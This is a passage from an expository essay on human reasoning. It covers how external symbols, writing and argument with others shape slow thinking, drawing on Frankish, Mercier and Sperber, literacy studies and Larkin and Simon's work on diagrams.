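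Their other example is a syllogism: all A are B, and no C are B, so no A are C. A person can draw a circle for A inside a larger circle for B, with a separate circle for C, and see that the conclusion holds. People can also do this with imagined circles. Rumelhart and colleagues believe that the ability to do it in the head comes from the ability to do it on paper, as mental multiplication comes from written multiplication. If so, people's ability to reason without paper is not evidence that they could have learned to do so without it.

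If this suggestion, usually called internalisation, is right, people who learned with different marks or objects should calculate differently in their heads. According to Hitch et al., people trained on an abacus, which represents numbers as patterns of beads on rods, say they picture one when they calculate mentally, and they seem to depend on visual and spatial memory in a way that others do not. *Decade effects in mental addition* gives evidence that the base-ten convention of ordinary written numerals affects even the simplest steps of mental addition, although nothing about quantities themselves makes ten a special boundary.

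Both findings fit internalisation, but they do not prove the stronger claim that the mental skill could not exist without the external one. English number words are also built on tens, so the decade effects could come from speech as much as from writing. The abacus users show that training shapes how people calculate, which a defender of the standard view would accept.

Language is a harder case, because the distinction between external and internal is less clear. Rumelhart and colleagues suggest that people first learn to follow instructions from others, then learn to remember an instruction and give it to themselves, and that following it is essentially the same process in both cases. They also imagine a network that takes in a sentence and settles on an interpretation and a reply. Two people with such networks could hold a conversation, and a person who also had a model of somebody else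 could hold an imaginary one. A person could also react to their own sentences. Because a sentence expresses only part of what the person had in mind, the words they choose influence what they think next.

### Thinking as something a person does

Frankish starts from dual-process theory and reaches a similar view in *Technology and the Human Minds*, a chapter of *The Mind-Technology Problem* (2021), edited by Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito. The chapter proposes that Type 2 thinking is thinking that involves intentional actions, which people perform because they want something and believe the action will help them get it. Type 1 processing happens without the person having to do anything. *Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction* (Frankish, 2013) compares the difference to that between singing, which a person does, and pumping blood, which the heart does.

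Long division on paper is the clearest example, because it breaks a problem that people can't solve intuitively into smaller ones that almost everyone can. People write down the numerals deliberately to get the answer, but when they need to take two from seven, they just see that the result is five.

Frankish explains how this works using an idea the philosopher Daniel Dennett called autostimulation in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). It means producing a word, image or mark to set off one's own automatic responses to it. Dennett imagines that it began among early speakers who were used to asking one another for help. One day somebody asked a question when no one else was around, heard it, and found themselves answering it. Nobody can test this story, but the habit is familiar. People looking for the remote control ask themselves where they left it. They sketch a garden, look at the sketch,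 and feel that something about it is wrong.

According to Frankish, speech is the most powerful means of autostimulation because it can express almost anything. In an example from Frankish's earlier work on inner speech, Frankish is invited to a party with colleagues, feels no strong inclination either way and silently asks, "Do I really want to go?" The question brings to mind that Henry will probably be there, and then that Henry will want to talk about the budget cuts. This idea is so unpleasant that Frankish decides not to go. Each sentence prompts a memory, a prediction or a feeling, which Frankish puts into words that prompt the next, and no step requires logic.

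Pictures work the same way. Many people, when asked how many windows their home has, imagine walking through it and count them. Someone choosing a place for a picnic can picture each option and notice how they feel about it. Frankish's definition covers words and images whether they are on paper, spoken aloud or only imagined.

Frankish takes his account of how children learn to do this from the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whom Rumelhart and colleagues also cite. An adult first guides a child through a task with questions, suggestions and instructions. The child then imitates the adult by talking aloud to themselves, which psychologists call private speech, and eventually says the same things silently, as inner speech. Frankish thinks something similar happened over human history, with people first prompting one another and later themselves.

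On this account, the reflective mind is a set of learned habits. Frankish borrows Dennett's comparison of it to a virtual machine, a program that makes one computer behave like another. The brain supplies perception, memory, emotion and attention, and the habits organise them into a system that can plan and argue.

The definition explains the usual features of slow thinking without extra assumptions. Type 2 thinking is slow because each step requires a round of Type 1 processing. It is serial because people can perform or imagine only one symbolic action at a time. It is conscious because people attend to the words and images they produce, and attention makes these available to the rest of the mind. It draws on working memory because that is where people hold an imagined sentence. It allows decoupling because people can say or picture things that are not true.

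Frankish's definition of Type 2 thinking differs from the one that Evans and Stanovich use in how it classifies work done on paper. If loading working memory makes thinking Type 2, a person who writes everything down is doing less Type 2 thinking than a person who does the same sum mentally. For Frankish, both people's thinking is fully Type 2, since both choose to perform each step in order to get the answer. It is hard to see how an experiment could decide between two definitions, but Frankish's fits ordinary usage better here, because few people would say that a mathematician who uses a pencil is thinking less deliberately.

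### Two arguments against a separate reasoning system

Frankish has two reasons for preferring this account to the standard one. The first is that the standard theory doesn't explain what carries out the inferences in Type 2 processing. Theorists list components such as working memory, representations kept separate from belief, and executive control. But storing sentences and attending to them is not enough to draw conclusions from them. Some process has to turn "the bat costs a dollar more than the ball" into an equation, for example. Frankish proposes that Type 1 processing does this, one small step at a time.

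The second argument is that evolution is unlikely to have produced a general-purpose reasoning system. Such a system could consider any subject, including distant places and things that do not exist, and would be extremely powerful. The human brain seems to have evolved by enlarging what it had and adding specialised abilities, such as language and understanding other people's minds. Frankish cannot see what problem in the ancestral environment would have required a general-purpose reasoner, which would have been far more complex than any of those problems called for. Autostimulation needs no such system. Other animals have forms of working memory, attention and executive control, and language probably evolved for social purposes. Early humans would have had to add only the habit of using language on themselves, though once it spread, natural selection may have favoured brains that picked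 it up easily.

The first argument is stronger because it identifies a real gap, and the reply that Type 1 processing fills it is specific enough to examine. The argument from evolution depends partly on what we can imagine about the distant past. It also works only against the version of the standard view in which evolution produced a complete reasoning system. Evans and Stanovich stopped referring to two systems, and they could say that evolution improved working memory and the ability to suppose things, while culture supplied the rules.

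Everything a person uses in slow thinking was already in their memory and available to Type 1 processing, so Frankish also has to explain why saying some of it silently should make so much difference. Frankish gives several reasons. Different parts of the mind may be unable to share information directly, but all of them can respond to a sentence or image. People also learn which questions and procedures are useful, much as they learn to drive. Finally, memory contains far too much that could be relevant, and a question brings up only a few items. Putting one of these into words brings up others related to it, and so on, so that people reach ideas that the original problem would never have prompted directly.

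These replies are plausible, though the first depends on a disputed theory of how the mind is divided. Slow thinking also involves more than inner speech. Frankish's account includes pictures and sketches, and some people who have lost most of their language to brain damage can still solve difficult reasoning problems.

### Whether imagined marks can replace real ones

Reasoning done in the head is a more serious test of the account. If mental multiplication imitates written multiplication, the imagined digits have to be held in working memory. Hitch et al. conclude that people can hold only a few items in visual memory. A person who pictures multiplying 343 by 822 has to keep eight or more digits in mind, and they will fade.

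Frankish concedes in a note to the 2021 chapter that long division soon exceeds working memory and requires an external record. Rumelhart and colleagues likewise claim only that people can work through simple enough problems in imagination. These limits weaken the idea that inner and outer symbols are interchangeable. An imagined digit can prompt the next step as well as a written one, but it lasts only as long as the person keeps attending to it, while the written digit stays on the page.

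The results from Furst and Hitch support this, and they also limit what inner speech can explain. Repeating "the" once a second raised errors only when people had to remember the figures, so inner speech was evidently keeping the numbers available. It therefore does not seem necessary for every step of a familiar procedure when the figures are in view. Frankish could reply that the written figures prompted the steps, and that people can still talk to themselves between repetitions. But if the written figures can prompt the steps, inner speech matters mostly when nothing on the page can replace it.

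In *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that conscious reflection consists entirely of sensory images, including inner speech, held in the limited store of working memory, together with learned procedures. He argues that people have no separate workspace for consciously handling abstract thoughts. As support, he cites Stanovich's work, which attributes differences in how well people reason to fluid intelligence, a disposition to reflect, and "mindware", Stanovich's term for the rules and procedures a person has learned. Carruthers thinks that sensory working memory fully accounts for fluid intelligence, so none of the three requires a separate workspace.

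The theory explains why reasoning ability and working memory are correlated. If people think with images, those who can hold more of them steady in mind can follow longer chains of thought. But the standard view also predicts this correlation, which is not enough to show that sensory working memory fully accounts for fluid intelligence.

### What determines the next step

When someone multiplies on paper, the layout largely determines what to write next. Most problems come without such a layout. For example, nothing in the bat-and-ball puzzle prompts a reader to call the price of the ball *x*.

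Carruthers describes how the next thought might arise in such a case. In the essay's example, Jane is asked to test a rule of the form "if P then Q" by turning over as few cards as possible. Suppose the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other, and the cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Like most people, Jane first wants to turn over the A, but then she pauses. The request activates various memories, which compete for attention, and the winner is a sentence about having taken a logic course. She silently asks herself what the course taught, which starts another search and brings up a well-practised line about looking for a case where the first part is true and the second false. She now sees that the 7 needs turning over too, since an A on its back would break the rule.

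On this description, an automatic attention system picks Jane's next thought, with no one inside her head choosing it. The system rates each candidate for relevance to her current goals and values, and the highest-rated one enters working memory. Rumelhart and colleagues similarly suggest that a network could represent goals as patterns of activity that influence how it settles. They devote only a paragraph to this idea and did not build a network to do this. They describe their ideas about thinking in general as highly speculative.

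The account is least complete in explaining how people choose their autostimulations. Frankish says that they choose intentionally, but they cannot always do so by deliberating. If a person had to think about which question to ask themselves, they would need to ask themselves a question about that, and so on without end. Some of the questions must simply occur to them. The philosopher Galen Strawson argued more radically from this kind of observation that people may act when they set their mind to a problem, but that the thoughts that follow are closer to reflexes than to actions.

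One reply is that people do many things on purpose without deciding on each part. A person walking to a bus stop does not decide on every step, but takes each one intentionally because it serves the aim of getting there. Frankish's own reply is that people do not need to know in advance which question will help. If they knew, they would already have solved the problem. Instead, they try things, follow hunches from earlier problems, and often reach a dead end. This seems to be an accurate description of what people do, but it does not explain where the hunches come from or how people recognise a dead end.

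Carruthers also says that a wandering mind is active, just as a person strolling aimlessly around a garden is, who still decides which way to turn. If daydreaming involves small decisions too, intentional action cannot be what separates reasoning from other streams of thought. The difference would have to lie in how firmly a goal controls the sequence of thoughts.

Such control is demanding. Furst and Hitch found that having to alternate between letters and days impaired students' addition even when the figures stayed in view. Recognition and visible marks were therefore not enough, and something also had to keep the students on the right step. Frankish's account can accommodate this because it includes attention and executive control among the brain's general resources, and denies only that any part of the brain exists solely for Type 2 thinking. But this brings the account closer to the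 standard view than "fast recognition working through symbols" suggests.

Defenders of the standard view have not explained executive control either, so they cannot claim an advantage here. Critics have long complained that the "central executive" in Hitch and Baddeley's model of working memory is a homunculus, a little person in the head who does whatever the theory cannot explain. Hitch et al. admit that much about it remains unexplained. They add that computer models of verbal short-term memory have no such control, and need extra assumptions to simulate how that memory is used in mental arithmetic.

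### What is left for the word "reasoning"

The steps in the table multiply 343 by 822 only when taken together, and the same procedure gives the right answer for any two numbers as long as each step is correct. Frankish would say that reasoning is organising such steps towards a goal. In this sense reasoning is as real as multiplication, even if each step is only the recognition of something familiar. A similar question is whether language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece, reason when they write out intermediate steps before answering.

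This reply works well for procedures that somebody has already perfected. A child can follow the school method and get the right answer without knowing why the third line ends in two zeros. To understand why, the child has to see that the 8 stands for 800. A defender of the account can say that this too is recognition, after more practice with a better representation, such as a rectangle divided into hundreds, tens and units. That may be true, but the account still has to explain how somebody thought of the rectangle.

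Rumelhart and colleagues observe that people find it very hard to invent new external representations, and suggest that doing so may be "the highest human intellectual ability". They concede that this ability might be evidence of a kind of abstract thinking that their account leaves out. They reply that individuals rarely invent such systems from nothing. People usually modify an older system, the changes build up over long periods, and schools teach the result, so a pupil who learns to multiply on paper benefits from insights that took many generations to develop.

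## The view that long reasoning came from writing or from argument with other people

Some scholars think that people owe long reasoning in general, like long multiplication, mainly to writing. Others think it comes from arguing, which is much older than writing and probably about as old as language.

If long reasoning came from writing, genetic evolution cannot have produced it. Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, points out that people have been writing for only 5,000 to 6,000 years, too short a time for the brain to evolve mechanisms specialised for reading. Children build those mechanisms as they learn to read. If long reasoning depends on writing, adults who never learned to read should find it very difficult, however intelligent they are.

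### How a fixed text exposes contradictions

*The Consequences of Literacy* (Goody and Watt, 1963), the best-known statement of this view, compares how societies with and without writing pass on their knowledge of the past. In one example, from the state of Gonja in northern Ghana, people said around 1900 that the founder, Ndewura Jakpa, had had seven sons, each of whom had ruled one of the state's seven main divisions. Two of the divisions disappeared at about that time, and sixty years later people said that Jakpa had had five sons.

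The story could change without anyone lying, because people repeat what still matters to them and, when they tell a story from memory, have no earlier version to compare it with. Something similar happened among the Tiv of Nigeria, who cited long genealogies in court cases. British officials wrote these genealogies down. Forty years later, the Tiv said the written lists were wrong, while the officials treated them as fact. Neither side realised that the genealogies had changed to fit current relations between groups.

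To notice a contradiction, a person has to compare two statements. This is difficult in speech because spoken words don't last. The literary scholar Walter Ong observes in *Writing Restructures Thought* that the start of a spoken word has gone by the time the speaker reaches the end. The number of possible contradictions also grows quickly with length. Five claims form 10 pairs that might conflict, but forty claims form 780 (40 × 39 ÷ 2). Someone who can keep about four chunks in mind cannot check 780 pairs from memory, whereas a reader can turn back and compare any two claims.

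In *Orality, Literacy, and Modern Media*, Ong imagines a person without writing who works out a solution a few hundred words long. The person has no way to repeat it exactly, or to check whether they have done so. Notched sticks may jog the memory, but they cannot bring back a complicated series of claims. Ong doubts that anyone could even put such a solution together.

Scholars call this family of claims the "literacy hypothesis". As the psychologist David Olson describes it, the hypothesis is that formal logic came partly from a new awareness of language. Readers usually cannot ask a writer what a sentence meant, so they learn to separate what it states from what the writer probably had in mind. Logic depends on that separation because a conclusion has to follow from the premises as stated.

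The Gonja and Tiv examples are good evidence that people without records may not notice their traditions changing over decades, but much weaker evidence about whether someone without writing can follow an argument for ten minutes. Goody and Watt acknowledge that societies without writing use set forms of speech, ritual recital and professional remembrancers to protect some material from change.

A fixed text does not guarantee criticism either, because readers must be willing to look for contradictions in it. Goody and Watt cite the historian Felix Jacoby, who noted that once Athenians had written their traditions down, no chronicler could remove Kekrops from his place as the first king, whatever the chronicler privately believed. Goody later wrote, in a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Jack Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, that literacy encouraged criticism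 and commentary but also "the orthodoxy of the book".

### Revising, proving and calculating on the page

The psychologist Merlin Donald thought that external memory, from cave paintings to computer files, began a new stage in human cognitive evolution. Heersmink and Carter (2017), in *The philosophy of memory technologies*, explain his distinction between an "engram", a single entry in the brain's memory, and an "exogram", an external record of an idea. For Donald, the most important property of exograms is that people can keep refining them. A writer can correct one step of an argument and leave the rest unchanged. This is much harder mentally, because memories in the brain blend with one another and with new information.

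People can also build on written results that they did not work out themselves. Madary (2021), in *Engineering the Minds of the Future*, cites the philosopher Edmund Husserl's point that mathematics would not have progressed far if mathematicians had had to re-prove every earlier result before using it.

In *The Shaping of Deduction in Greek Mathematics* (1999), the historian Reviel Netz attributed much of Greek mathematicians' success in writing proofs to the lettered diagram and a small stock of set phrases. Euclid's first proposition uses both. It starts with a line AB and two circles, one centred on A that passes through B and one centred on B that passes through A. C is one of the points where the circles cross. AC equals AB because both are radii of the circle around A, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the circle around B. Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other,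 so the triangle ABC has three equal sides.

With the letters, a writer can identify one line in the drawing in a short phrase, and a practised reader can accept each familiar phrase at sight. On Netz's account, a long proof could be convincing because it consisted of small steps that readers accepted immediately. This fits the view that slow reasoning is repeated recognition, with the set phrases working much like chunks. Netz relies on close reading of surviving texts, which shows how Greek mathematicians reasoned but not whether people could have developed proof in some other way.

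The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes argued in *Formal Languages in Logic* (2012) that notation also helps people set aside what they believe. Most people accept invalid arguments like the earlier one about cigarettes because the conclusion is obviously true. With letters in place of the words, the same argument becomes "no A is B, some C are B, so some A are not C." Nobody has an opinion about A, B and C, so it becomes natural to look for a counterexample. One is the case where A contains only the number 1, B only the number 2, and C both numbers. Both premises are then true, but the conclusion is false because the only member of A is also in C.

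Letters are not enough by themselves, however. The standard version of the card-turning puzzle in Carruthers's example about Jane, which psychologists call the Wason selection task, has almost no content to mislead anyone, but only about one person in ten solves it. Notation helps people who have learned its rules, and most of them learned those rules at school, so it is hard to tell whether writing or schooling improves their reasoning.

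### Literacy without schooling

The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932, while the Soviet government was opening schools and collective farms there. He told them, for example, that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He asked what colour the bears there were. Unschooled villagers often declined to draw the conclusion. One replied that he had seen a black bear and did not talk about things he had not seen. Villagers with even a year or two of schooling usually gave the expected answer.

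Ong's *Orality and Literacy* uses Luria's interviews with villagers to support the claim that literate people think differently even when they are speaking. But a refusal to answer is weak evidence that someone cannot reason. Luria asked one villager whether cotton, which grows only where it is hot and dry, could grow in England, where it is cold and damp. The man said he did not know, but that going by Luria's words, it should not. He could evidently make the inference but did not want to vouch for a place he had never visited. The schooled villagers had also taken up new kinds of work on collective farms, so Luria's comparison could not separate the effects of literacy, schooling and work.

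In the 1970s, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a better comparison among the Vai people of Liberia, which they described in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). The Vai have their own script, which people learn from friends and relatives and use mostly for letters and records. Some Vai also learn to read Arabic to study the Qur'an, and others learn English at school. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who had learned to read outside school with people who had gone to school and people who could not read.

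In general, people who read only the Vai script did no better than non-readers on tests of logic and abstract thinking. Schooled people did better on several tests, particularly when they had to explain their answers. Reading alone had narrow effects, which matched how people used their script. For instance, Vai readers were better at explaining a board game to someone who did not know it, just as a letter writer has to explain things to an absent reader. People who had memorised the Qur'an were better at recalling a list that grew by one word at a time.

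Later work suggests that much of what schooling adds is a willingness to accept premises for the sake of argument. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris (2005) found that unschooled adults in Recife, Brazil, reasoned much more accurately from unfamiliar premises when the experimenters presented the premises as describing a distant planet. Schooling may also have broader effects. Madary cites a meta-analysis of more than 600,000 people, in which those with more years of education scored higher on intelligence tests. Madary warns that able people may stay in school longer, but the analysis included studies of changes in the school-leaving age, which largely avoid that problem.

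This evidence contradicts the claim that learning to read makes a person logical. It leaves open a narrower claim, that people need writing to build, check and correct arguments too long to hold in memory. Scribner and Cole did not test this claim, because their problems were short and the Vai did not use their script for long arguments. The historical evidence is mixed. Pāṇini's grammar of Sanskrit, from about the fifth or fourth century BC, consists of nearly 4,000 short rules that depend on one another, and students learned it by heart. Scholars disagree about whether Pāṇini used writing to compose it.

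### The same problems read and heard

Experimenters can test the effect of text more directly by giving literate people the same problem either in writing or aloud. Geipel and Keysar (2022), in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, did this in five experiments with 1,243 people. The problems all had a tempting wrong answer. For example, people often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Many also say that a runner who passes the person in second place is now in first, but the runner is in second.

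| Task | Correct after listening | Correct after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a false assumption in a question (89 people) | 43% | 53% |
| Riddles, in a Chicago laboratory (353 people) | 25% | 35% |
| Riddles, online (239 people) | 37% | 47%, one phrase at a time |
| Riddles, online (263 people) | 37% | 54%, normal text |

The last two rows come from one experiment and share the same 116 listeners. In the first two experiments, listeners did as well as readers on control questions without a tempting wrong answer, so they had evidently heard and understood the questions. An experiment in Beijing gave a similar result in Chinese. Accuracy was lower on riddles with a tempting wrong answer than on control problems, by 26 percentage points for listeners and 15 for readers.

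The online experiment is the most relevant to the literacy hypothesis. Some participants read each riddle one phrase at a time and could not go back. They did worse than people who saw the whole text, but still scored ten points higher than listeners. More than half of the 17-point advantage of normal reading over listening therefore did not depend on rereading. In every condition, participants answered on a new page after the question had disappeared.

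Geipel and Keysar suggest that people associate writing with school and work, where they have to be careful, and speech with casual conversation. In the experiment with trivia questions, people who read the first half did about equally well on the spoken questions that followed, as if a careful attitude had carried over. This explanation is plausible, but pacing may also have mattered, since people who read phrase by phrase could pause whenever they liked, while listeners had to keep up with the recording. All the participants could read, so the experiments cannot show how people who never learned to read would have performed.

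The results partly answer the earlier question of whether writing helps people who fail to check an intuitive answer. Reading helps a little, but people who read the riddles in the Chicago experiment still got about two-thirds of them wrong.

### Reasoning as argument

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to judge the arguments that others offer them. On this view, discussion is the normal setting for reasoning, and solitary reasoning is a secondary use of the ability.

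The view that long reasoning came from argument starts with a problem in communication. People gain a great deal from what others tell them, but speakers sometimes gain by misleading. Listeners protect themselves by deciding whom to trust and by checking whether a new claim fits what they already believe. But if they rejected everything that did not fit, they would miss useful information and never correct their own mistakes. Arguments help because a speaker whom the listener does not fully trust can start from premises the listener accepts and show that it would be inconsistent to accept them and reject the conclusion.

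Mercier and Sperber think that reasoning comes from an intuitive mechanism that deals with reasons, rather than from a separate system. People sense that a reason is strong or weak just as they sense that a face is angry, and they can deliberately link several such judgements into a longer argument. Frankish similarly holds that each step in slow thinking comes from Type 1 processing, but he gives a different explanation of why people started to link the steps.

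The theory predicts that people will mostly look for reasons in favour of their own view, because those are the reasons they need to persuade someone else. This "confirmation bias", which psychologists usually treat as a defect, can be useful in a discussion, because each side looks for support for its own position and leaves the other side to find the weaknesses. A person reasoning alone has nobody else to find them. People can find counterarguments when the view is not their own. When experimenters gave mock jurors a verdict different from the one they had reached, nearly all could argue against it.

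In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Hugo Mercier tested whether people judge other people's arguments more critically than their own. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then judged arguments supposedly written by other people, one of which was actually their own. More than half of those who did not notice rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when the answer was wrong. The argument was in writing both times, so the important difference was whose they thought it was.

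### Problems solved alone and in groups

The theory also predicts that people will reason better when they discuss a problem with others who disagree. For the Wason selection task, Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), give the usual success rate for individuals as about 9% and cite an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) in which 75% of groups solved it.

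Groups are likely to do somewhat better than individuals simply because they have more chances to include somebody who can solve the problem. If each person has a 9% chance, the probability that at least one member will solve it is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%, for a group of five and about 43% for a group of six. Moshman and Geil's groups had five or six members, so even if every solver had convinced the rest, this would not account for a rate of 75%. Some groups must have found the answer by discussion although no member would have found it alone. The experiment included only 20 groups, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

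Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), tested whether the others in a group just follow the most confident person. They used this problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because they do not know whether Linda is married. But the right answer is yes, because it holds in both cases. A married Linda would be looking at the unmarried Patrick, and an unmarried Linda would have the married Paul looking at her.

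In the group experiment, 22% of participants solved this problem alone and 63% gave the right answer after discussing it in groups of three to five. Eleven of the 22 groups in the analysis had at least one member who had understood it beforehand, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In four of the eleven, the person with the right answer was not the most confident member. Three more groups solved the problem although none of their members had done so alone. Afterwards, 39% of participants solved two related problems alone, one of which had a different answer. This was a stricter test, but the drop from 63% suggests that some people had agreed with their group without fully understanding the solution.

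Trouche and colleagues also tested arguments without group discussion. In online experiments, participants who had given the wrong answer read one short argument for the right one, written by another participant. Between 39% and 49% changed their minds. Nobody who had understood the problem switched to the wrong answer after reading an argument for it. In a control experiment, participants read the same arguments about a similar problem whose right answer was "cannot be determined". Only one of 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded to change, so the people who changed their minds in the other experiments were not just responding to the wording.

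This supports the claim that people can recognise a good argument, but it also shows that they do not always need someone in front of them to do so. Receiving reasons as well as answers seems to matter more. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

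Discussion usually helps less than it does on the Wason task. Massolo and Traversi asked Argentine psychology students whether the conclusions of eight arguments followed from their premises, first alone and then in groups. Accuracy rose from 71% to 78% on factual subjects and from 67% to 77% on arguments about abortion. On the factual subjects, groups accepted more of every kind of argument, valid or invalid, so part of their improvement may have come from a greater readiness to accept any argument. When only one member had been right beforehand, the group reached the right answer only 27% of the time. On the arguments about abortion, the majority's initial view predicted the groups' answers better than whether any member had been right.

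### Objections to the argumentative theory

The success of groups is good evidence about when people reason well, but weaker evidence about why they evolved to reason. People who had evolved to solve problems alone could also benefit from hearing a solution they had missed. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that there can hardly be archaeological evidence of early humans arguing, and rely instead on how well the features of reasoning fit its proposed function. Their best example is confirmation bias, which makes sense in someone trying to persuade others but is hard to explain in someone trying to find the truth alone.

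Some of the evidence that people judge arguments well also depends on people's own judgments of which arguments are strong. In a classic experiment, students who would have to take a proposed exam were persuaded more by strong arguments for it than by weak ones, but the experimenters had chosen the arguments by testing in advance which ones people found strong. A commentary published with Mercier and Sperber's article called this circular. The objection does not affect the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, where logic determines which answer is right.

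Group discussion can also make people reason worse. Mercier and Sperber expect this when everyone already agrees, because members collect more reasons for the shared view and nobody challenges them. Moshman likewise concludes that groups can be more or less rational than their members. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion works best when people have the same incentives but disagree. These conditions are common in logic-puzzle experiments but much less common in politics.

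Another objection to the argumentative theory is that people also use arguments to make up their own minds. In *Query theory*, Weber and Johnson describe people finding out what they want by arguing with themselves. Mercier and Sperber could reply that this is an imagined debate, much as Frankish treats inner speech as a conversation that people learned to have alone. But that reply works less well for calculation, because someone multiplying 347 by 286 has no opinion to defend. The argumentative theory does little to explain why the task is hard or why a pencil makes it easier.

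### How to tell the two accounts apart

Both accounts hold that people find mistakes in their thinking more easily with help from outside their own heads. This help comes from writing, which keeps earlier claims available for comparison, according to the literacy hypothesis, and from other people's objections, according to the argumentative theory. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, Dutilh Novaes combines the two by describing a proof as a dialogue between a Prover, who wants to establish a conclusion, and a Skeptic, who asks why each step follows and looks for counterexamples. Someone who writes a proof alone has learned to play both parts and answers the objections of absent readers.

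Long, sound arguments in societies without writing would support the argumentative theory. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins found some evidence of them in the Trobriand Islands, where he analysed land disputes in village courts. In *Culture and Inference* (1980), he concluded that the litigants, who argued entirely in speech, used the same forms of inference as educated Westerners. Their arguments had several connected steps but were much shorter than a mathematical treatise, and the litigants could rely on their opponents and the audience to remember what they had said.

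Evidence that people reason better alone with paper would favour the literacy hypothesis. The clearest test would compare people working alone with pairs who can talk, and give paper and pencil to half of each group. The problems should include puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and long calculations without one. Existing results suggest that conversation would help most with the puzzles and paper with the calculations. If pairs without paper could check an argument with forty claims as well as one person with paper, the case for writing would be much weaker. This seems unlikely, because even if two people divided the claims perfectly, they could keep only about eight chunks in mind together.

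## Whether notes and diagrams store information or change the problem

Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and each number can be picked only once. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Ben starts with 2, Ana takes 5 and Ben takes 8. It is now Ana's turn, and 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 are left.

If Ana takes 4, she threatens to win with 6, because 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, so Ben has to take 6. He then holds 2, 6 and 8 and can win with either 7 (2 + 6 + 7) or 1 (6 + 8 + 1). Ana can take only one of these, so she loses. If she takes 7 instead, she threatens to win with 3, Ben has to take it, and with sensible play the game ends in a draw. Most people have to do a lot of adding to work this out, and it is easy to overlook a sum.

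The same position looks different when the numbers form a square, with a letter in place of each number a player has taken:

```
   B   7   6
   9   A   1
   4   3   B
```

With 2, 5 and 8 back in their places, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. The game is therefore noughts and crosses. Ben has two opposite corners and Ana has the centre. A player can see, without adding anything, that if Ana takes the corner marked 4, Ben blocks her at 6 and has three corners, with two lines open.

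The list and the square record the same facts, and anyone who knows the rules can work out one from the other. If paper only relieves memory, the two should help equally, but if slow reasoning is recognition working through symbols, the layout should matter because it affects what people can recognise. Furst and Hitch's experiments on addition could not separate these views because they varied only whether the numbers were in view, not how they were written down.

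### The same information at a different cost

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence between records. Two records are informationally equivalent if a person could infer everything in one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. Ana's list and square are only informationally equivalent.

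To use a record, a person has to find the items needed for the next step (search), notice that they fit a rule the person knows (recognition), and draw the conclusion (inference). Larkin and Simon argue that layout has large effects on search and recognition but little effect on inference.

They illustrate search with a problem from elementary physics. A weight hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end of the rope holds up part of a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B and then under pulley C to the ceiling. Pulley C holds up the rest of the second weight. If nothing moves, how heavy is the second weight compared with the first?

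Solving the pulley problem takes only two facts. A rope pulls equally hard along its whole length, and a pulley with a rope on both sides carries both pulls. Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of 25 short statements, such as "this weight hangs from that rope", and counted how many items a simple computer model had to check at each step.

| Step | Conclusion, if the first weight is 1 | Items checked |
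|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rope pulls with 1 on the first weight | 25 |
| 2 | It also pulls with 1 on the other side of pulley A | 7 |
| 3 | The rope holding up pulley A pulls with 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 |
| 4 | It also pulls with 2 between pulleys B and C | 19 |
| 5 | It pulls with 2 on the far side of pulley C | 14 |
| 6 | Pulley C pulls on the second weight with 2 + 2 = 4 | 22 |
| 7 | The second weight is 1 + 4 = 5 | 31 |

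The total is 138. The last step adds the most to the total because the model has to check that no other rope holds up the second weight, which means searching all 25 statements and the six results so far. In a diagram, everything about a rope is next to the rope. After working out the pull on one rope, the model only has to look at the one or two neighbouring places, so it goes through the same seven steps with almost no search.

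The figure of 138 comes from a computer program that reads a list in a deliberately simple way. People would skim the list, and might well draw the pulleys after the second sentence. The model is also built on the assumption that shifting attention to a neighbouring spot takes almost no effort. The example explains how a layout could save work, but experiments are needed to measure how much work it saves people.

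A geometry problem illustrates recognition. Two lines cross between two parallel lines and cut both, and one of the crossing lines divides the other's segment in half. The task is to prove the two resulting triangles are identical in shape and size. The rules for the proof refer to angles and sides, but the problem statement doesn't mention angles. Larkin and Simon's program started with 15 items and had to add 78 more, in 41 steps, just to list the points, segments, angles and triangles that anyone can see in a drawing. The proof itself took five steps. Larkin and Simon suggest that a person who draws the figure gets the 78 items with almost no effort.

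Defenders of the memory view can accept that layout matters, because a poor layout leaves people with more to remember even if every fact is on the page. Larkin and Simon point out that a person working from the list has to remember the latest values while searching for the next fact. The memory view therefore doesn't have to claim that equivalent records help equally. The more useful question is whether layout still matters when people have the same amount to remember.

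### The number game in four layouts

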